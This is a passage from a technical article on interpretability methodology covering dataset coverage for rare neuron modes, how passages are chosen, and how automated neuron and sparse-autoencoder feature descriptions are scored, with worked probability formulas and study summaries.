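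The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token, and survives a pass through random layers, so it matters which parts of the network are randomized. The paper's test on Pythia-160m kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings of place names alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates. This fell to about 38 percent after the random layers, and was clearly higher in the trained model's final layers. Randomizing the embeddings too would have made the trained layers appear to add information that the embeddings already contained.

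In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with fresh noise at every token, the scores fell to near chance.

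The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been correct, since those features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which are easy to describe. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to more varied tokens, but the average score did not capture this difference. A high score can therefore show that a description predicts activations, but not that training produced anything interesting.

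Comparison with a randomized network does not help with the cooking neuron either, because a neuron that learned to detect recipes in training can easily score higher than a random one. To find out whether the neuron responds to French or to cooking, the researcher needs French texts about other subjects and recipes in other languages.

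## Which texts to collect: coverage and rare meanings

A description of a single neuron can only cover what the neuron did on the texts someone collected. If most of a researcher's French texts are recipes, for example, a neuron that responds to cooking can look like one that responds to French.

### One neuron, four datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this clearly in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, questions paired with Wikipedia sentences, Wikipedia itself, and self-published books. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers that represent a sentence in BERT's final layer, not MLP neurons. For each neuron and dataset, annotators looked for a pattern shared by the sentences with the highest activations. They often found a clear one, but the same neuron tended to show a different pattern in another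 dataset. They found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons also showed clear patterns that tended to differ between datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. And annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

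The first two reasons also apply to a map. The easternmost cities in a list of US cities are all in New England, and those in a list of Brazilian cities are all on the coast around Recife. Someone who saw only one list might mistake its clear pattern for the meaning of longitude, for example by concluding from the US list that longitude measures how much a city belongs to New England.

MLP neurons are somewhat less prone to this illusion, because a neuron with a threshold is inactive on most texts, whereas every sentence has some position along a direction. But Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that their "social security" neurons fired on many unrelated phrases in a larger set of texts. A list of top passages can also mislead if a dataset contains nothing the neuron responds to, because the list will still have 20 entries, all with weak activations. It helps to compare activations across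 datasets, not just rankings.

Sparse autoencoder features also look different in different datasets. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe such features and then scored the descriptions. They repeated this on several collections of text, including the Pile, a large mixed collection, and C4, which consists of web pages. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best-scoring on C4 overlapped less than two random lists would. Differences in subject matter can explain why a feature for computer code scores badly on Wikipedia, but they are a weak explanation here because both collections are general text. The samples were small, at 10,000 passages of 32 tokens per collection, so chance differences between samples probably explain part of the result.

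### How many tokens it takes to see a rare mode

A mode is one group of related cases in which a neuron fires. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied, for example, responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. If a mode occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, the probability that $n$ independent tokens contain no example of it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

To see the mode at least once with 95 percent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

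$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a mode occurs on one token in a million, a dataset of 2,000 texts with 128 tokens each (256,000 tokens in total) has a 77 percent chance of missing it. A 95 percent chance of including it at least once requires about 3 million tokens. Such a mode will still occur about a thousand times when a model processes a billion tokens.

The table gives the probability of missing a mode for three dataset sizes. The second is 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, which Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models, lists for a set of features in Qwen3-4B. The third is the size Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2.

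| How often the mode occurs | 256,000 tokens | 2.1 million tokens | 100 million tokens | Tokens needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 77% | 12% | Almost 0 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 97% | 81% | Almost 0 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.7% | 98% | 37% | 300 million |

Covering a whole layer takes more. Suppose each of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has one mode that occurs on one token in a million. With 256,000 tokens, the researcher would miss the rare mode of about 11,100 neurons, and with 3 million tokens about 717. The probability of missing at least one is no greater than the expected number missed. For $d$ neurons, keeping that number at or below 0.05 requires

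$$n \approx \frac{\ln(d/0.05)}{p},$$

or about 12.6 million tokens here. This holds even if the modes tend to occur together. Because the number of neurons enters only through a logarithm, covering 14,336 neurons takes only about four times as many tokens as covering one.

One example is rarely enough to recognize a mode, though. Seeing at least ten examples of a single one-in-a-million mode, again with 95 percent confidence, takes about 15.7 million tokens. Researchers also don't know $p$ in advance. They can use the formula to calculate how rare a mode can be and still probably appear in the dataset, but no dataset can rule out a rarer one.

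### Why tokens from one document count for less

The formula assumes independent tokens, but a word that appears once in a document often appears again. Suppose documents have 1,000 tokens, and a one-in-a-million mode occurs ten times in every document that contains it. Then only one document in 10,000 contains the mode, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires about 30,000 documents, or 30 million tokens, which is ten times as many as the formula gives.

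Short excerpts from many documents are therefore better than a few whole documents. In this example, 3 million tokens amount to 3,000 whole documents, which would miss the mode 74 percent of the time. The same number of tokens taken as 128-token excerpts from about 23,400 documents would miss it about 17 percent of the time, if the ten occurrences are scattered at random within a document.

Some neurons, however, respond to things that only long texts contain, so short excerpts miss what activates them. Taking an excerpt from the middle of a document also changes every token's position and removes the earlier text the model would have used. A dataset of excerpts therefore needs some full-length texts.

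### Neurons that never fire

Some neurons don't fire even once in a large sample of text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted these neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron that doesn't fire has an activation of exactly zero. The sample had more than 20 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, computer code, court documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired. All the neurons that never fired were in the first half of the network.

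Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, but acknowledge that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. If a neuron never fires on 20 million independent tokens, we can be 95 percent confident that it fires on fewer than about one token in 6.7 million. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, so a neuron just below this limit could have fired about 27,000 times during training.

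Some of the silent neurons may well fire on text that the sample didn't include. In the same half of the network, many of the neurons that did fire responded to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors. A detector for a rare token would not fire in any sample without that token. One could look for such neurons with little compute by running each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in OPT's vocabulary through the model.

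The weights can settle some cases. The block's rescaling step gives every vector that reaches the neurons a length of about $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in the residual stream. If $w$ is a neuron's input weights and $b$ its constant, both adjusted for the learned constants of the rescaling step, the input to the ReLU can't exceed

$$\lVert w \rVert \sqrt{D} + b.$$

If this is negative for a neuron, the neuron can never fire and is truly dead. If it is positive, some vector might make the neuron fire, but there may be no text that produces that vector.

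Other neurons fire only at certain positions in a text, whatever the text is about. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer each fire at particular ranges of positions, and together they cover all 2,048. A neuron that fires only after position 1,000 would look dead in a dataset of 128-token excerpts.

How many neurons stay silent also depends on the model's design. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies the rescaling step after each block instead of before. In models that use GELU or SwiGLU, activations are almost never exactly zero, so the number of silent neurons depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

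There is direct evidence that sparse autoencoder features often fail to fire because of the text sampled. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied an autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. On 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens, an average of 15 percent of the features in a layer never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5 percent never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the training data, the figure was 1 percent even with short passages.

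The accuracy of the descriptions did not reveal the missing features, because a feature that never fires gets no description and is left out of the median. When a language model used the descriptions to tell which passages activated a feature, its median accuracy was 74 percent for descriptions based on the web text and 76 percent for those based on the Pile.

### Choosing which activations to read

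A common neuron may fire thousands of times, so someone has to choose which passages to show the person or language model that writes its description. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens per feature and compared three ways of choosing them: the strongest activations, random activations, and equal numbers from each of ten bands of activation strength.

Descriptions based on the strongest activations were usually too narrow. One described a feature as a buffer, something that separates or protects, but a sample from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader description based on that sample was 93 percent accurate at distinguishing activating passages from others, compared with 74 percent for the narrow one. Random choice can also fail, as it did for another feature, where it led to vague remarks about prepositions and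 articles that were 54 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. The strongest activations for that feature led to a description about food and leftovers that was 89 percent accurate.

Descriptions based only on the strongest activations did worse overall. Paulo and colleagues could see this because they drew their test passages equally from all ten bands. Testing on the strongest passages alone would have hidden the difference.

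A larger corpus makes this problem worse. The 20 strongest passages are the top 0.2 percent of 10,000 activations but only the top 0.002 percent of a million. If a neuron's main mode often produces stronger activations than its second mode ever does, collecting more text will not bring the second mode into the top 20, and the researcher will not read the passages that show it even though the corpus contains them.

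The effect of taking equal numbers of passages from ten bands depends on how one draws the bands. Paulo and colleagues used deciles, each containing a tenth of all activations, and got scores very similar to those from random choice. To see why, suppose a neuron has fired 10,000 times, and only 100 of those activations are above half its maximum. A random sample of 40 passages misses all the strong activations 67 percent of the time. A sample of four passages from each decile misses them 66 percent of the time, because only the top decile contains any. If one instead divides the range at half the maximum and takes 20 passages from each side, half of the sample is strong.

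Cammarata raises the same choice between percentiles and fractions of the strongest activation, and is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons. Bands of equal width greatly underrepresent weak activations, which distorts how common each mode appears. To recover the real proportions, the researcher has to record how many activations each band contains and weight the results by those counts.

Random texts, chosen without regard to whether the neuron fires, are poor material for writing a description. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 will usually not fire at all in 2,000 random tokens. Random texts are useful for estimating how often the neuron fires and how often a description wrongly predicts that it will. But most of them are so unlike the activating texts that a crude description is enough to tell the two apart. Paulo and colleagues warn that random texts can't show whether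 a feature responds to a word in general or only in one context, because the word will rarely appear in them.

One draw of passages is not enough either. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated the draw of activating passages from the same corpus, the top ten features under three of their four scoring methods overlapped about as little as they would by chance. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed, so their wording did not reveal the problem. They recommend repeating the draw several times. Scores are unreliable if stable differences between features account for less than half of the variation, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance.

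### Texts written for the purpose

Researchers can also write texts to trigger a neuron. This is the fastest way to test a hunch, since a few texts can replace a search through millions of tokens. Tigges and colleagues produced some that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of corpus text. However, written texts only test ideas the writer already has, and they can't show how often a mode occurs. A neuron can also respond to something incidental in an artificial string of words, such as repetition.

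A small set of hand-picked examples can make every neuron look equally good. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, tested ten neurons in CLIP, a model that connects images with text, using 30 images per concept. All ten scored close to the maximum of 1 for how well they separated their concept from the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. This is partly because Bocini chose neurons that were already known to be selective. But clear examples of ten different concepts are also easy to separate, and such a set contains few borderline cases that would reveal differences between neurons.

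### Texts that ordinary corpora lack

In November 2026, four days after Tigges and colleagues published their study, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objected that its conclusions depend on which prompts and documents it used. Researchers want to explain models partly to predict harmful behavior in new situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. testingthewaters proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. The post lists five kinds of text on which to test explanations:

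- prompts with a new pattern that the model must learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment, after which the model has to predict the next one
- gibberish made of random words or phrases
- glitch tokens, such as "solidgoldmagikarp", and other sequences that make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other texts that developers emphasize in later stages of training
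- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and other malicious prompts.

The post points out missing evidence but contains no experiments showing that the neuron descriptions fail. The coverage formula does support its concern. Suppose a mode occurs only in jailbreaks, on one token in 1,000, and jailbreaks make up one millionth of a corpus. Finding the mode takes about 3 billion tokens from the corpus, but only about 3,000 independent tokens from a collection of jailbreaks. A few small sets of unusual texts can therefore add more coverage than a much larger sample of ordinary texts.

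How much each kind of text matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to monitor a deployed model needs to collect jailbreaks and system prompts. Gibberish is less clearly relevant, since a neuron's response to random words may have no function.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router also affects which tokens researchers see for each neuron. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on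 the token.

### A checklist for a probing dataset

1. Decide how rare a mode the study needs to catch, and calculate the number of tokens from that. For a whole layer, use the formula with the logarithm of the number of neurons.
2. Count documents as well as tokens. Take short excerpts from many documents, and add some texts as long as the model normally handles.
3. Use at least two corpora that differ in kind, and look at each neuron's activations in each one before combining them.
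4. Add small sets of texts that the corpora lack, chosen for the intended use of the explanation. Keep them separate so that they don't distort estimates of how often a neuron fires.
5. For each pole, read passages from the whole range of activation strength, using bands that guarantee some strong activations, and record how many activations each band contains.
6. Draw the passages more than once and see whether the conclusions change.
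7. Keep one whole corpus for testing, since held-out texts from the same corpus share its gaps.
8. Report the name, size and subject matter of each corpus, the length of the texts, the rule for choosing passages, the number of draws, and how many neurons never fired.

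## Writing a neuron's description and scoring it

Once researchers have passages on which a neuron fires, someone has to say what the passages have in common. Researchers mostly did this by hand until May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do it for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. This was the OpenAI project whose best descriptions Huang and colleagues later audited. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the procedure, which many later methods have adapted, in three steps:

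1. Describe. GPT-4 reads the five passages that activate the neuron most, each 64 tokens long, along with the activation on every token. It then writes a short description.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 gets the description and new passages, but no activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, and bars stand for averages over all tokens in the test passages, the score is

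$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A perfect simulation scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes of the activations right. Each neuron had ten test passages, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random.

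Most descriptions scored badly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.151, and only about 1,700 neurons (0.6 percent) reached 0.8. In their summary of the project, OpenAI's researchers add that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Human descriptions were still better than GPT-4's. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

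The researchers also acknowledged more fundamental limits. A short description may not capture a neuron that has many functions or responds to something people have no word for. The descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, so they don't show whether, for example, a neuron that fires on periods makes the model capitalize the next word or helps it count sentences. Because a description captures only a correlation, even one with a high score may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

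### Trained describers

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce improved the procedure and applied it to both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main change was to write many candidate descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

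They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidate descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons. They trained the same model further on the highest-scoring descriptions, then had it write 25 candidates for every pole in the network. To make scoring affordable, they also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate activations. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

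On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and those of a human expert 0.55. The comparison was not quite even, because the automated method had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert made about three. The trained simulator had also learned from machine-written descriptions, which might have favored the automated ones. Choi and colleagues checked this by using an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model as the simulator. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Changing the simulator made far more difference than changing who wrote the descriptions, so scores from studies with different simulators are not comparable. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 does not show a fourfold improvement, because the two projects studied different models and used different simulators and test passages.

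When the best of 25 candidate descriptions is selected, its score is partly due to luck, as it is when the best of thousands of neurons is selected. The effect was small here, since the scores of 100 winning descriptions on fresh passages differed from their original scores by only 0.04 on average. A trained simulator may also learn associations between wording and activations that no human reader would make, which is harder to detect and can let a description score well without being very informative to a person.

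### One description for each mode

A single description of a polysemantic neuron is likely to be vague or incomplete. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to write one description per mode. GPT-4o first writes several broad descriptions of the strongest activations and splits them into single conditions, such as "fires on the # that starts a comment in Python code". A clustering method then groups these conditions by meaning, rather than grouping the passages themselves, and the most typical condition in each group becomes a draft. GPT-4o revises each draft for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions in each, and a simulator picks the one that predicts activations best.

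Liu and colleagues tested the system on four layers in each of three models. The final descriptions scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the drafts in every layer. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average score rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

They present this as an advantage over descriptions written in a single pass, but the drafts in the comparison were already split by mode, so the gain comes from the revision. Liu and colleagues compare their system with that of Choi and colleagues only through examples, so it is unclear whether splitting improves the scores. They also studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, and these may not be typical.

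The number of groups is not a reliable count of modes either, because the method groups wordings rather than activations. It found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in the other two models. One Llama neuron fires on the names of US cities such as Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Stillwater. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. All three seem to describe one mode, the first too narrowly, the second about right and the third too broadly. Every city Choi and colleagues list for this neuron has a university, so "US college towns" might cover it.

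### Too broad or too narrow

A description is too broad if it covers texts on which the neuron doesn't fire, which lowers its precision, and too narrow if it leaves out texts on which the neuron does fire, which lowers its recall. One can test whether a description is too broad by writing texts that fit it and checking whether the neuron fires, and whether it is too narrow by collecting texts on which the neuron fires and checking whether they fit.

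In their audit, Huang and colleagues ran both tests on descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers then searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it fit the description. They combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

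which is high only if both are high. The precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 reported earlier go with an average F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the originals did contain real information.

Many of the errors are easy to understand. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for color words responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the missed firings may have been very weak. A higher threshold would probably have improved recall but could only have lowered precision.

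Some descriptions are too vague to test. More than 30 percent of those from the OpenAI project contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Different readers would predict different activations, so any score depends partly on how the simulator interprets the phrase.

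### Why rare firing hides errors

Descriptions with scores above 0.8 could have so many errors because the ten test passages rarely revealed them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is only 0.5 percent, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

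The number of false predictions also depends on how rarely a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and its description gives the right answer for 95 percent of the passages on which the neuron fires and 95 percent of those on which it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the neuron fires on 100, and the description correctly predicts 95 of them. But it also predicts firing on 5 percent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 passages. Its precision is

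$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995}\approx 1.9\%.$$

In general, if the neuron fires on a share $f$ of passages, the description predicts a share $R$ of these, and it wrongly predicts firing on a share $q$ of the rest, then

$$P=\frac{Rf}{Rf+q(1-f)}.$$

In a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, the same description would have a precision of 95 percent and a correlation of 0.90 with the neuron's firing. On ordinary text, the correlation is 0.13. To reach even 50 percent precision there, the description would have to be correct for 99.9 percent of the passages on which the neuron doesn't fire.

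Whether this matters depends on what the description is for. A description with 2 percent precision is nearly useless for predicting when the neuron will fire, but it may be good enough to tell this neuron apart from a hundred others.

### Which scores notice a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two simple tests on 18 ways of scoring descriptions. Both tests start from labels marking which inputs contain the right concept for a neuron. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds wrong positive labels at random until there are twice as many positive labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. A usable scoring method should give a lower score in both tests. A method passed a test if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent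 of neurons.

The table shows why many scores fail. The second and third columns are for a neuron that fires on 1,000 of a million passages and a description that starts out perfect, so every score starts at 1. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of passages that both make the neuron fire and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The last two columns give the share of real neurons and probes for which Oikarinen and colleagues found a drop in the score.

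| Score | Half the labels missing | As many wrong labels added | Drop found, missing labels | Drop found, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 24% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |

Recall doesn't penalize extra labels, because it is calculated only from passages on which the neuron fires. For the same reason, showing people a neuron's strongest passages and asking whether a description fits them can't reveal that the description is too broad. Precision doesn't penalize a description for being too narrow, so "Wednesday" can get a perfect score for a neuron that fires on every day of the week. Accuracy fails both tests because, on almost all passages, the neuron doesn't fire and the description doesn't fit, so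 either error barely changes the score. F1, IoU and correlation ignore these easy cases or give them little weight, so both errors lower the score.

The result for correlation holds only if the test passages are a random sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues took half of the passages from a neuron's strongest activations, as the OpenAI project had done, extra labels lowered the correlation in only 60 percent of cases. The mixed sample contains too few ordinary passages to show that a description is too broad. Choi and colleagues used an even more skewed sample, with 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones.

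A second experiment used neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked the right descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on random samples reached 0.88, F1 and IoU both reached 0.81, recall reached 0.67, and correlation on the mixed samples reached only 0.66.

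### Weaker activations and missing modes

Even a description with a high F1 can miss a whole mode. Suppose 95 percent of a neuron's firings are on Colorado and 5 percent are on tornadoes. The description "Colorado" has perfect precision, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.97. Someone would find the tornado mode only by reading the firings that the description failed to predict and noticing that they have something in common.

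A description can also be true only of a neuron's strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect such a description leaves out in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron's activation to zero and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images with the strongest activations accounted for 1.5 percent of a neuron's total effect, and the top tenth of images for 31 percent. Neurons in language models may differ, since many of them have activations near zero on most tokens.

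One ResNet-50 neuron fires strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs. Earlier methods described it only in terms of snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$\hat a(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x).$$

Here $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that a person would say concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. If snow has a weight of 3 and dogs have a weight of 1, the formula predicts 3 for a ski slope and 1 for a dog on a lawn. The phrase "snow or dogs" would not capture this difference.

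The method first estimates probabilities for thousands of concepts, either from existing labels or with a model that matches images to text. It then fits weights with a penalty that drives most of them to zero. Finally, it builds a short list by adding the most useful concept at each step, and stops at ten concepts or when adding another hardly helps. Because it fits all images, not just those that activate the neuron strongly, it can find weaker modes.

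For ResNet-50, the activations predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. For MLP neurons in an image transformer, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.17. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced ResNet-50 neurons' activations with the predicted ones, their descriptions scored only 0.07 on a scale where always predicting the average activation scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, so a moderate correlation can leave most of a neuron's effect unexplained.

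A weighted sum assumes that a neuron adds its responses to different concepts. The snow-and-dogs formula predicts 4 for a dog in the snow, even if the neuron doesn't add the two responses. For a neuron that fires on birds only when they are flying, the formula must include "flying bird" as a separate concept. The method would also take more work to apply to a language model, because someone would have to estimate the probability of every concept at every token.

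### True of the input, irrelevant to the output

None of these scores measures whether the model uses the concept a description names. Huang and colleagues tested this for descriptions that mention numbers, verbs, times or places, which made up 27 percent of those from the OpenAI project. They built tasks that depend on the concept, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometers. They swapped in activations from a different prompt, as in the proposed test of the "years" neuron, to see whether the answer changed to match that prompt.

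Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except in the tasks about numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words did much better than both. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of these produced 80 percent of the possible effect. Choosing neurons this way had an advantage, since it used activations on the test prompts. Still, the result shows that the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, and that the descriptions were little help in finding them. No single neuron changed the model's answers, so a description of one neuron may name a concept that the model represents across hundreds of neurons.

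### Scores that don't depend on the description

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Many studies therefore use two less compute-intensive tests from EleutherAI, a research group. In detection, a language model reads a description and decides whether each passage activates the neuron or feature. In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

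Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that the way researchers build such tests can reveal the answers. In stored fuzzing tests of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, the software had highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that only counted highlighted tokens, given the number for non-activating passages, was 97 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for the language models that had read the descriptions.

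The data from the OpenAI project have a similar flaw, because the files list the five strongest passages first. For 400 neurons, a rule that used only this order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's simulations had 0.160. Someone who knows only which passages are the strong ones can therefore score about 0.2, although this doesn't mean that GPT-4 exploited the order or that the descriptions were useless.

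A good control is to give the scorer a description of a different neuron or feature. When Chen did this with passages cut at random positions, the average correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so the score depended on the description for these passages. Chen found that the level of a score gives little information by itself, but found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong.

Rewording a description without changing its meaning is another useful check. Van der Ben and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoder features. Differences in score between features mostly remained after rewording for simulation and detection, but not for fuzzing. The researchers advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Simulation scores were affected more by the random draw of passages than by rewording, and the draw alone accounted for 59 percent of their variation on Pythia-160M.

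### Which scores to report together

A claim about what makes a neuron fire should be reported with both precision and recall, the activation that counts as firing, and how often the neuron reaches it. F1 can't replace precision and recall because it doesn't show how a description needs to change. An F1 of 0.56 may come from a description with perfect recall and a precision of 0.39, which needs to be narrowed, or from one with perfect precision and a recall of 0.39, which needs to be broadened. Precision should refer to ordinary text. If the test contains extra passages where the neuron fires, the formula above converts the results to precision on ordinary text.

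It also helps to report recall separately for strong and weak activations, and for each mode if the neuron has several. Correlation measures how well the description predicts how strongly the neuron fires. It should be computed on a random sample, or on a mixed sample in which each passage is weighted by how common its kind is. Also reporting the correlation on strong and random passages is useful only for comparison with older studies.

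Readers need to see each score alongside the score of a mismatched description and that of the best simple rule that ignores the description. They also need to know which model made the predictions, how many candidate descriptions it scored, and whether the final test used passages that weren't used to choose the best candidate. A claim about how the model uses the neuron also requires the result of an intervention.

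## How many examples a description needs

A description's score is an estimate, because a different set of test passages would give a somewhat different score. With enough passages, the estimate comes close to the score the description would get on all text of the same kind. The number of passages needed depends mainly on how rare the relevant ones are, and much less on how many descriptions or neurons the researcher considers.

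### Naming a neuron as learning in reverse

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats naming a neuron as the reverse of training a network. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, while naming searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a neuron. Both searches use a limited sample to find the best match, so part of that match's score may be luck, and learning theory provides limits on how much.

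Suppose a researcher has a list of $|C|$ concepts and $n$ random passages, and counts the neuron as firing above some threshold. A concept's accuracy is the share of passages on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, or neither is the case. For one concept, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the measured accuracy is off by $r$ or more with a probability of at most $2e^{-2nr^2}$. The probability that this happens to any concept on the list is at most $|C|$ times as large. Setting this to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives

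$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured accuracy is then within $r$ of its true value. The reasoning is the same as for Bonferroni's correction.

The winning concept is at most $2r$ worse than the best one on the list, because in the worst case the best concept's measured score is too low by $r$ and the winner's is too high by $r$. Zhu and colleagues used the same limit for probes, with classifiers instead of concepts.

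For 1,000 concepts, 95 percent confidence and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(40{,}000)}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 2{,}119.$$

To guarantee that the winner is within 0.05 of the best concept, the margin must be 0.025, which takes four times as many passages, or about 8,477.

The number of passages needed grows slowly with the length of the list. Yan and colleagues used one list of 1,198 concepts and another of 20,000 English words, and the second requires only about 560 more passages than the first. Even a list of every ten-word sequence from a 20,000-word vocabulary would need only about 20,500 passages in total.

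For a single description chosen in advance, the formula gives 738 passages. But Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 385 for the same margin in the worst case, and about 140 if the true score is near 0.9.

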